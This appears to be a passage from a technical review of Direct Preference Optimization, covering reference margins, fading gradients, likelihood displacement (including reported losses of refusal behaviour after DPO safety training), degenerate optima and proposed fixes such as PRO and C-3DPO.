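At $\beta=10$, the votes hardly change the reference model's odds. Each AlpacaFarm pair has four raters, and a unanimous vote is counted as odds of about 1,000 to 1. Raised to the power of $1/10$, those odds multiply the reference odds by only 2, and a three-to-one vote multiplies them by 1.12. Yet the reported ideal accuracy for Zephyr at this setting is 90%, while its supervised starting model ranks about 42% of the pairs correctly. To reach 90%, roughly five-sixths of the pairs that the starting model ranks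 incorrectly would need to have responses whose probabilities are within a factor of two of each other. One extra token with a probability of one half creates a factor of two, and whole responses usually differ by much more.

More recent measurements allow a rough replacement. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback. The margins had a standard deviation of about 47, and close to 45% of them were negative. If the margins follow a bell curve and $\beta$ is 0.1, a four-to-one vote on every pair would give an ideal accuracy of about 66%. Treating every vote as 1,000 to 1 would raise it to about 94%.

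The ideal policy would then still be more accurate than most real ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how strongly people agree, and few datasets record that. Disagreement also weakens the inference that the objective itself would correct almost every wrong ranking, because at realistic levels the ideal policy may keep a good part of the wrong rankings that persist in real ones.

### Premature satisfaction

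Yuan and colleagues (February 2026) trace the problem to the gradient. Apart from a constant factor $\beta$, a DPO update weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. This weight starts at one half and shrinks as the policy margin rises above the reference margin, even if the policy margin is still negative. For a pair the reference model ranks wrongly, the weight therefore starts to shrink while the ranking is still wrong, which they call "premature satisfaction".

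In their example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference margin is −3, and training has raised the policy margin to −1. The weight is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.119, less than a quarter of its starting value. The policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one. A loss that used only the policy margin would have a weight of $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73.

Choosing $\beta=1$ makes the effect look stronger than it usually is in practice. At $\beta=0.1$, the same margins give a weight of 0.45, barely lower than at the start. Yuan and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 when they trained DPO models. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to 0.119 only once the margin has risen by 20, for example from −30 to −10. Margins of that size are common for whole responses, so the problem is real for pairs with large negative margins, but it hardly affects pairs with small ones.

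A simplified calculation shows how much the fading slows training. Suppose that a pair's margin rises at a speed proportional to its weight and that no other pair affects it. After a rise of $u$ the weight is $1/(1+e^{\beta u})$, so the time needed to bring the margin from $-c$ up to zero is proportional to

$$\int_0^c (1+e^{\beta u})\,du \;=\; c+\frac{e^{\beta c}-1}{\beta}$$

If the weight stayed at one half, the time would be $2c$. The table compares the two.

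| Reference margin ($\beta=0.1$) | Weight when the ranking turns | Time relative to a constant weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.43 | 1.1 times |
| −10 | 0.27 | 1.4 times |
| −30 | 0.047 | 3.7 times |
| −50 | 0.0067 | 15 times |
| −100 | 0.000045 | 1,100 times |

At a margin of −10, the fading gradient delays the reversal of the ranking only slightly, but at −100 the pair's own gradient will effectively never reverse it. In a real network, pairs share parameters, so training on one pair changes the margins of others, and these numbers are only a rough guide to when the effect matters.

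DPO gives two pairs the same weight if their margins have risen by the same amount, even if one started at +30 and the other at −30. The criticism is that the second pair, which the reference model ranks wrongly, needs more weight than the first.

A better reference model reduces the problem without removing it. Among the three versions of Llama-3-8B that Yuan and colleagues compared on UltraFeedback, the stronger ones had fewer negative margins, but the one trained with SimPO still ranked 45% of pairs wrongly.

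Their training runs also give some idea of how much the reference term matters. They trained two policies from the same supervised checkpoint of Llama-3-8B, one with DPO and one with a modified loss that replaces every negative reference margin with zero, and kept everything else the same. The DPO policy ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly, and the policy trained with the modified loss ranked 60.4% correctly.

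Both policies started with the same weights, so the 4.5-point difference comes from the reference margins. This supports the gradient account, because removing the negative margins corrected more rankings. But about 40% of the pairs were still wrong with no negative margins in the loss. Most of the remaining errors in this run therefore had another source, such as starting weights that training didn't move far enough, poor transfer from training pairs to new ones, or mistaken labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility. If the reference model is right and the label is wrong, a stronger push amplifies the error, whereas DPO's fading weight limits it.

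### The claim of conditional equivalence

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang and colleagues argue that wrong pairs undermine DPO's theoretical basis. They claim that the usual conclusion from DPO's derivation, that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, holds only under an assumption that nobody had noticed.

Their argument begins with the margin of the best RLHF policy, which follows from the closed-form solution:

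$$m^*=m_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference margin is negative enough, $m^*$ is negative too, and the best RLHF policy gives a higher probability to the response that people reject. Yang and colleagues say that DPO's derivation assumes this never happens. Their theorem is that RLHF and DPO optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $m^*$ is positive for every pair in the data.

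The derivation doesn't need this assumption. It solves the closed-form solution for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta(m^*-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

This identity holds whether $m^*$ is positive, negative or zero, because the formula contains only the difference between the two margins. In the earlier example with three responses and $\beta=1$, the reference margin for A over B is −2.48 and the best policy's margin is −1.10, so the supposed assumption fails. The formula still gives $\sigma(-1.10+2.48)=\sigma(1.39)$, or 80%, which is exactly the share of people who prefer A. The Bradley-Terry model requires the better response to have a higher reward, but not a higher probability under the policy.

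Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix, where they write that the substitution "holds regardless of the sign" of the optimal margin. They say the assumption is needed for a different reason. The DPO loss on a pair always falls as the policy margin rises, so DPO pushes the margin towards infinity, while RLHF has a finite optimum that may be negative if the reference model ranks the pair wrongly.

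But the loss keeps falling as the margin grows only if every label prefers the same response. When people disagree, as in the three-response example, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$ equals the share of people who prefer $y_w$. The RLHF optimum has the same margin, whether that margin is positive or negative.

The proof of their theorem contains the same mistake. To show that the methods differ on a wrongly ranked pair, it raises the best RLHF policy's margin slightly and shows that the DPO loss falls. This step counts only the votes for the preferred response. It also doesn't use the fact that the optimal margin is negative, so it would work equally well on a pair that the reference model ranks correctly. If the step were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF never agree, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

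If 80% of people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when $\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})=1.39$. Raising this quantity by 1 from there lowers the loss on a vote for A from 0.223 to 0.088 but raises the loss on a vote for B from 1.609 to 2.474, so the average loss rises from 0.500 to 0.565. These figures are the same for any reference margin.

Azar and colleagues pointed out that DPO and RLHF can still differ in practice when each pair has only one label. But this difference affects pairs the reference model ranks correctly as much as pairs it ranks incorrectly, so whether it arises doesn't depend on the reference model's quality.

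### The gradient and the measured rate of violation

To support their claim, Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradient is small when the reference margin is very negative. In ordinary DPO, this isn't true at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half. A pair with a very negative reference margin has a small weight from the first step only if training starts from a different model that already ranks the pair much better than the reference model does.

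The second is a measurement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$. They report that the optimal RLHF margin would be negative for 45.5% of pairs, which they take as proof that the failure is "far from a corner case". Their calculation of the optimal margin used the reward difference within each pair. Divided by $\beta$, that difference averaged 0.20, so the average reward difference was 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the better response in a pair with that difference only 50.5% of the time.

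Either the labels contain almost no information, or the reward scores are not on the scale that Bradley-Terry requires. The second is much more likely, since a model can order responses well while scoring them on a different scale. In effect, the 45.5% is the share of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. If four in five people agreed on every pair, the reward term would add about 14 to each margin instead of 0.20. Under the same bell-curve approximation, the optimal margin would then be negative for about a third of the pairs. That is still a large share, but the best RLHF policy would also rank those pairs wrongly.

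### The reply about RLHF

Yang and colleagues anticipate this last point in another appendix, where they accept that RLHF also produces a policy that prefers the rejected response under these conditions. They reply that RLHF openly optimises reward minus a KL penalty, so if the result is bad, a developer can find the cause and lower $\beta$ or improve the reward model. DPO, they argue, "silently optimizes a different objective", and its loss curve gives no sign that anything is wrong.

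Part of this reply depends on the claim that the objectives differ, which fails for the reasons above. Developers can also lower $\beta$ in DPO, with the same effect on the optimum. Unlike DPO, RLHF uses a separate reward model, which developers can test and replace on its own.

They are right that the DPO loss can fall and implicit-reward accuracy can rise while the policy still ranks a large share of the pairs wrongly. RLHF's usual training curves are no better for detecting this, though, because neither the average reward nor the KL distance measures how the policy ranks the two responses in a pair.

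### A falling loss with a wrong ranking

The sound part of the argument concerns policies whose margin lies between the reference margin and zero:

$$m_{\mathrm{ref}}<m_\theta<0$$

In this region the loss has fallen since the start of training but the ranking is still wrong, as with the earlier pair whose margin rises from −10 to −4. Yang and colleagues call it the "undesirable solution space". They introduce the term for pairs on which the optimal RLHF margin is negative, but the region exists for every pair the reference model ranks wrongly, and its width is the size of the reference margin.

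On the pairs where they say the methods diverge, the RLHF optimum is itself in this region, because $m^*$ is above the reference margin but below zero. A DPO policy that settles there may have reached the same result as RLHF. The region is a problem if the goal is to rank every pair correctly, whichever method produced the policy.

Their comparison with margin ranking, a standard method in search engines, shows how the region arises. A margin-ranking loss falls to zero once the better item's score exceeds the worse one's by a target amount. Yang and colleagues show that as $\beta$ grows, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches

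$$\max\big(0,\;m_{\mathrm{ref}}-m_\theta\big)$$

The target is the reference margin, which is negative for a pair the reference model ranks wrongly, so the loss can vanish while the ranking is still wrong. At ordinary values of $\beta$, the corner in this function becomes a gradual bend with a width on the order of $1/\beta$, or about 10 at $\beta=0.1$. A pair with a reference margin of −3 lies well inside the bend, so the loss still gives it a useful push when its trained margin reaches zero. For a pair with a reference margin of −50, the loss behaves much like the limiting form.

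Yang and colleagues also observed the region during training. They deliberately worsened Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, which raised the share of wrong pairs to 53%, 57% and 60%. They then ran DPO on the remaining data with its labels intact. At the first step no pair was in the region, since the policy and reference margins were equal. The share of pairs in the region rose as wrong pairs began to improve, then fell as some of their policy margins crossed zero, though many stayed just below it.

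They attribute this to the fading gradient, which would produce this pattern. But the worsened model supplied the starting weights as well as the reference margins, and a policy that starts with more wrong rankings has more to correct even if the reference term has no effect. The experiment therefore shows that pairs remain in the region, but not how many remain because of the reference term.

A developer can check for this during training by recording the share of pairs with $m_\theta>0$ alongside the usual implicit-reward accuracy. This adds almost no computation, because the DPO loss already requires the policy's log-probabilities for both responses. Implicit-reward accuracy minus this share equals the share of pairs in the region, minus the share that the policy still ranks correctly but by a smaller margin than the reference model did.

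## The view that the loss leaves the policy undetermined and the starting weights decide the rest

A policy's margin on a pair can rise while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, give a one-line proof that DPO allows this: multiplying the policy's probabilities for both responses by the same number doesn't change the loss. They find that the same is true of IPO, which also uses only the difference between the policy's margin and the reference model's.

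On this view, the labels and the reference model determine the ratio between the two responses' probabilities in each pair. The rest of the trained policy depends on the starting weights and on how training on one response changes the probabilities of others.

### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation with two unknowns. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels on a pair favour the other response. The DPO loss on that pair is then at its minimum whenever

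$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

This is the pair-odds formula again. In the example, $\beta$ is 1, $\varepsilon$ is 1/11, and the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. The reference odds are 2 to 1 and the label odds are 10 to 1, so the trained model must make the preferred response 20 times as likely as the rejected one.

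Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation, and so do 0.004 and 0.0002. In the first case, the rejected response has become more likely along with the preferred one. In the second, both have become less likely, and the preferred response has lost four-fifths of its probability. The two probabilities can't rise past a sum of 1, but they can fall arbitrarily close to zero and still satisfy the equation.

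The RLHF objective doesn't have this freedom. Its KL penalty covers every response, so a complete set of rewards gives exactly one best policy.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from an altered RLHF objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the data. Each response contributes $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the penalty, which is lowest when $\pi$ is $1/e$, or about 37%, of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Over all responses, these terms add up to at least zero, but when the sum covers only two responses, lowering both towards that level reduces the penalty. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the best policy under the altered objective cuts every response in the data to at most 37% of its reference probability. Real training need not reach that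 policy, but both objectives give the same loss, so the loss can't steer training towards the one whose penalty covers all responses.

### A training step with one free logit per response

Training begins at particular probabilities and moves in small steps, which is how the start comes to matter. The simplest case gives each response $y$ its own adjustable score, or logit, $z_y$, with

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{z_{y'}}}$$

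The sum cancels in the policy margin, leaving $m_\theta=z_A-z_B$ for a pair in which people prefer A to B. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_A$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. The derivative with respect to $z_B$ is the same with the opposite sign, and for every other response it is zero. So each DPO step raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount. After a total shift of $s$, the probabilities are proportional to

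$$\pi_0(A)\,e^{s},\qquad \pi_0(B)\,e^{-s},\qquad \pi_0(C),\ \pi_0(D),\ \dots$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Rescaling multiplies all the unrated responses by one common factor, so they keep their starting proportions to one another.

In the earlier example, A, B and C start at 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. A shift of 1 changes these to about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.50. C, which nobody rated, gains slightly more percentage points than A. C gains because B starts out more likely than A, so lowering B frees more probability than raising A uses up. Unrated responses therefore gain probability at first if the policy ranks the pair wrongly, but lose it from the first step if the policy ranks the pair correctly.

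With $\beta=1$ and a four-to-one vote for A, training stops at a shift of $\ln 2$, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.13, 0.40 and 0.47. Relative to C's probability, A's has doubled and B's has halved. This policy is optimal when C's reward is exactly halfway between those of A and B, although no one compared C with anything.

If training instead starts from probabilities of 0.01, 0.12 and 0.87 for A, B and C, with the same reference model, the starting margin between A and B is unchanged, so the loss is identical at every step. Training ends at about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.92. The two runs have the same data, reference margins and loss curve, but the first policy produces C about half the time and the second produces it more than nine-tenths of the time.

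With a single pair and logits that can move independently, the preferred response $A$ always becomes more likely. Its log-probability rises at a rate of $1-\pi_\theta(A)+\pi_\theta(B)$ per unit that $A$'s logit rises and $B$'s falls, and this rate can't be negative. In real training runs the log-probability of the preferred response often falls, which shared parameters can explain.

### Likelihood displacement

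In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of preferred responses falls while the loss falls. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding. When each response is a single token, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also changes the logits of other tokens.

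Suppose people prefer "No" to "Never", and the token vectors (invented for this example) are $(-1,0)$ for "No", $(-1.5,1)$ for "Never" and $(1,0)$ for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives $(0.5,-1)$. Adding twice this difference to the hidden embedding changes the logit of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −3.5 and that of "Yes" by +1. If the three probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end at about 0.53, 0.003 and 0.46. The margin of "No" over "Never" has risen by 2.5, which lowers the loss. But "No" differs from "Never" partly in being less negative, and moving the embedding in that direction favours "Yes".

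Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Some of the largest falls were harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of the same word gained. Conflicts between training examples can't explain these results, because each run used only one example.

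For longer responses, they derived a score from the hidden embeddings at each position. If $H_w$ is the sum of these embeddings over the preferred response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The score is an approximation, because its derivation treats embeddings as freely adjustable and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, but it predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different scores. The probability of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a cause,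 didn't predict these drops.

A developer can compute the score from the starting weights before training. The same pair can have a high score with one starting model and a low score with another, so the starting weights affect which examples backfire as well as the model's initial output probabilities.

### Lost refusals

The most serious case in the same paper concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both or neither refused, a reward model chose between them.

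After DPO, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a supervised term, which directly rewards the preferred response, also prevented the drop, although filtering raised refusal rates further. The highest-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer might get much of the benefit by removing such pairs without computing embeddings.

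These models are small and now old, and Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless. Researchers still treat it as an open problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the Gemma refusals as its example of harm. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern, squeezing, in which both responses in a pair become less likely and probability collects on outputs the model is already confident in. The free-logit calculation makes this plausible, because if unrated responses keep their relative probabilities, those that started out more likely gain more.

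### The gradient-field argument

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, give another reason why the supervised fine-tuned start might matter. They treat the loss as a function of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, each divided by the reference model's probability for the same response. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2/x_1$ times as steep as the slope in $x_2$. Once the margin has grown, $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$, so the loss is steeper in $x_2$. They conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses faster than it teaches the model to produce good ones.

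The gradient of the loss also depends on where training starts. According to Feng and colleagues, if the fine-tuned model gives both responses high probabilities, the gradient is small and learning is slow. If it gives both low probabilities, the loss mostly pushes down the rejected response. A poor fine-tuned model could therefore start in an unfavourable region.

This argument is weaker than the one from shared parameters. Training adjusts a network's parameters, not its output probabilities, and the DPO loss has gradients of equal size with respect to the two log-probabilities. The slopes are unequal because they are measured with respect to the probabilities themselves. Feng and colleagues also set both reference probabilities to 1 to draw their surface. In ordinary DPO, the reference model is a copy of the starting model, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal 1 at the first step for every pair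 and every fine-tuned model.

The starting model matters if the analysis uses the policy's raw probabilities, but the conclusion about bad responses can then reverse. In the three-response example, the loss is initially 12 times as steep in A's probability as in B's, which favours raising the preferred response's probability. Feng and colleagues left experiments to future work.

### Degenerate optima

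Azar and colleagues showed that if every label on a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. They show that the loss then approaches its minimum whenever every rejected response approaches a probability of zero and every preferred response keeps a probability above zero, however small.

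In the three-response example, a policy that assigns probability 0.001 to A, zero to B and 0.999 to C is therefore as good as one that assigns 0.999 to A and 0.001 to C. Fisch and colleagues write that $\beta$ can limit the speed of training towards such a solution but "cannot alter the final destination".

A bad optimum can exist without training finding it. With free logits and one pair, A's logit grows without limit and B's falls, so the policy ends up giving A nearly all the probability. Fisch and colleagues get a different result for a very simple model with shared parameters, which chooses each word independently and ignores word order. For example, the vocabulary might have four words, with "yes I agree" preferred over "no I agree". DPO then raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by the same amount at every position in the response. In the table, all scores start equal,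 $\beta=0.1$, and every label favours "yes I agree".

| Shift in each score | Loss | Probability of "yes I agree" | Probability of "yes yes yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.598 | 2.1% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.437 | 0.2% | 75% |

The preferred response's probability rises slightly, then collapses while the loss keeps falling. Disagreement among the labels wouldn't prevent this. If the labels split four to one, the loss has a finite minimum at a shift of 6.9, where "yes I agree" has a probability below one in a million. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that such a model moves towards repeating whichever word best separates the two responses. Real language models take word order into account, so this example shows only that shared parameters can turn a harmless preference into a bad policy.

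### Early stopping

Real runs stop before the loss reaches its limit, which rules out the extreme cases where some probabilities are exactly zero. But Asadi and colleagues point out that stopping early still leaves the policy undetermined. Wherever training stops, the loss has determined only a ratio, and many policies share that ratio.

No single stopping point suits every pair, either. Fisch and colleagues argue that preferred responses degrade fastest when the two responses are similar. If a developer stops training early enough to protect those pairs, the model will learn too little from pairs whose responses differ clearly.

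Like the training loss, the validation loss depends only on margins, so it can't show whether preferred responses are becoming less likely. In the four-word example, the preferred response is most likely at a shift of about 0.7, where the loss is 0.626 and still falling. Tracking the log-probability of preferred responses, which DPO already computes, would reveal the decline. The lost refusals that Razin and colleagues reported also arose in ordinary DPO runs, not at a theoretical limit.

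Still, careful tuning can produce decent results. Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose their models and settings, and their DPO policy beat its supervised starting model in 64.2% of comparisons on a helpfulness dataset. Early stopping seems to make complete collapse unlikely if developers check what the model writes, but the starting weights and the path of training still determine which of the remaining policies results.

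### Restoring the regulariser

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the gap to a shortened part of the loss. For two responses, let $d$ be the difference in their implicit rewards and $p$ the share of people who prefer the first. The average DPO loss on the pair is $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$. Since $\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)=d$, it can be rewritten as

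$$-\Big(p-\tfrac12\Big)d\;-\;\tfrac12\Big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\Big]$$

The first term depends on the votes and rewards a larger gap in favour of the response people prefer. The second is smallest when $d=0$, whatever the votes, so it pulls the policy towards the reference model. If it were averaged over all pairs of possible responses, it would reach its minimum only if the policy matched the reference model everywhere. Ordinary DPO averages it over labelled pairs alone, so the pull acts only on differences within those pairs.

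The second term needs no labels, so one can also compute it for unrated responses. Guo and colleagues prove that with the full term restored, any best policy multiplies the reference probability of every unrated response by the same constant. The multiple is larger for responses people favour and smaller for those they reject. The reference model therefore determines the relative probabilities of unrated responses, which ordinary DPO leaves to the starting weights.

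Computing the full term would require every possible response, so PRO groups all the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. At one setting, the resulting loss is the same as the DPO loss with added artificial labels that mark each labelled response as tied with the hyper response.

These ties also slow the correction of wrong rankings. In the three-response example, the hyper response contains only C. With $\beta=1$ and half of the sampling weight on C, the four-to-one vote multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.8 instead of 4. A smaller $\beta$ can bring this factor back up to 4.

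The grouping also causes a problem in practice. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so the hyper response contains nearly everything a model might write, and its probability is close to 1 before and after training. The ties keep the labelled responses near their reference probabilities but don't control how probability moves among the unlabelled ones. Guo and colleagues accept that the method doesn't distinguish between unlabelled responses, and reply that the total probability of these responses is fixed and that most start out very unlikely. But a shift from many possible refusals to many possible harmful answers would happen almost entirely within that total. PRO could prevent it only indirectly, if keeping the probability of the labelled refusals from falling did the same for similar ones.

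The results are still encouraging. When Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and chose the best $\beta$ for each method, the pairwise version of PRO scored 29.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, against 19.2 for DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored by a language model, PRO scored 6.06 and DPO 5.52. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions. In another experiment, with Pythia-6.9B and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's stayed steady. This doesn't prove that the missing regulariser caused the growth, because responses also roughly doubled in length, from 113.6 to 235.6, under Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which should not have the gap.

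### Constraints on the pair

Asadi and colleagues instead add a second equation. They apply an increasing or decreasing function to each response's probability and require the sum over the pair to stay the same as under the reference model. They prove that the optimum under this constraint makes the preferred response more likely than it was under the reference model and the rejected response less likely.

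They tried one version that keeps the sum of the two log-probabilities fixed and another that keeps the sum of the probabilities fixed. In their example, with reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the first gives about 0.063 and 0.003, and the second gives about 0.029 and 0.001. Before rounding, both pairs have the required ratio of 20.

The choice also affects responses outside the pair. The table shows policies that all have the same DPO loss in the three-response example, with $\beta=1$ and a four-to-one vote.

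| What settles the remaining freedom | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free logits, starting from the reference model | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Free logits, starting with C at 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Fixed sum of log-probabilities for A and B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Fixed sum of probabilities for A and B | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

On this wrong pair, fixing the sum of log-probabilities moves more probability to the unrated response than unconstrained training from the reference model does. Doubling A's probability and halving B's leaves the sum of their log-probabilities unchanged but frees a quarter of the total for the unrated response.

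In practice, Asadi and colleagues add a penalty for breaking the constraint, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. They trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the results with DPO's on 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic version did best and beat DPO on MT-Bench. It also outperformed DPO with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, and the method helped at higher sampling temperatures on Reddit summaries written by GPT-J. The journal version, *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reports improvements over DPO on several models.

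Another fix, Contextual AI's Anchored Preference Optimization, changes the loss so that developers can specify how the probabilities of both responses should move, depending on how good the model is compared with the data. Fisch and colleagues instead train the policy to match reward differences from a separate reward model. This makes the targets finite, but each pair still gives only one equation. Because any one reward model may be wrong, another version of the method uses several and adds a KL penalty towards the reference model. On the helpfulness dataset, this version beat the supervised model in 65.8% of comparisons, only slightly more than DPO's 64.2%. The gains were larger when the preferences in the training data were misleadingly skewed towards short responses.

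Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one whose terms are smallest when a response keeps its reference probability. Their loss, SquaredPO, works like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, and that $\beta$ increases as the response becomes less likely. They report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO.

SquaredPO also changes wrong pairs much less than DPO does. At $\beta=0.1$, its loss on a pair falls to 0.01 once the rejected response drops to about 6% of its reference probability, even if the preferred response's probability hasn't changed. That raises the margin by only 2.8, whereas DPO needs a rise of 46 to reach the same loss. SquaredPO's gradient fades soon afterwards, so a pair with a reference margin of −10 would probably stay wrong at this $\beta$ unless training on other pairs corrected it.

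Keeping the probability of preferred responses from falling doesn't always produce the best model either. Asadi and colleagues observed that the best results usually came from making some responses outside the data more likely. They suggest studying which responses become more likely, because the probabilities of the two responses in a pair don't show whether the probability they lose goes to better or worse answers.

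## The view that limited models and limited training break the theory

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the best of all possible policies. If a network can't represent that policy, or training stops long before reaching it, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), the key assumption behind DPO's design is that this best policy is available. The derivation needs that assumption, but it doesn't need the condition that Yang and colleagues proposed.

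A limited model may have only one policy with the lowest loss, whereas an unlimited model can have many, but that single policy can be a bad one.

### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) treats DPO as a way of estimating rewards. Each setting of the network's parameters gives a policy, and each policy gives an implicit reward for every response to every prompt. If there are $m$ combinations of prompt and response, a full set of rewards is a point in $m$-dimensional space. A network with $d$ parameters can reach only a surface of at most $d$ dimensions within that space, and $m$ is vastly larger than $d$. The surface passes through the origin because the reference model's implicit reward is zero everywhere.

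The true rewards usually lie off this surface, in which case statisticians call the model misspecified. DPO then picks the point on the surface that best matches the votes:

$$r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\,\in\,\text{surface}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{\text{pair}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true vote share}\,\|\,\text{share predicted by } r\big)$$

Here $n_{\text{pair}}$ is the number of times people compared the two responses. The sum differs from the DPO loss only by a constant, which measures how much people disagree. If the true rewards lie on the surface, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors remain after DPO training.

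If the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it exactly, the starting weights do not affect the result. The architecture still determines which policies are available, and the reference model still determines the implicit reward of each one.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues' main example has no prompt and three responses (best, middle and worst) with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of people prefer best to middle, 73% prefer middle to worst, and 88% prefer best to worst. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so it has no wrong rankings to preserve.

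The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, which starts at zero:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{best},\ \text{middle},\ \text{worst})\;\propto\;\big(e^{-\theta},\ e^{\theta},\ 1\big)$$

Raising $\theta$ makes middle more probable relative to worst, as the voters want, but it also makes best less probable relative to both. Lowering $\theta$ does the reverse. No value of $\theta$ puts both best and middle above worst.

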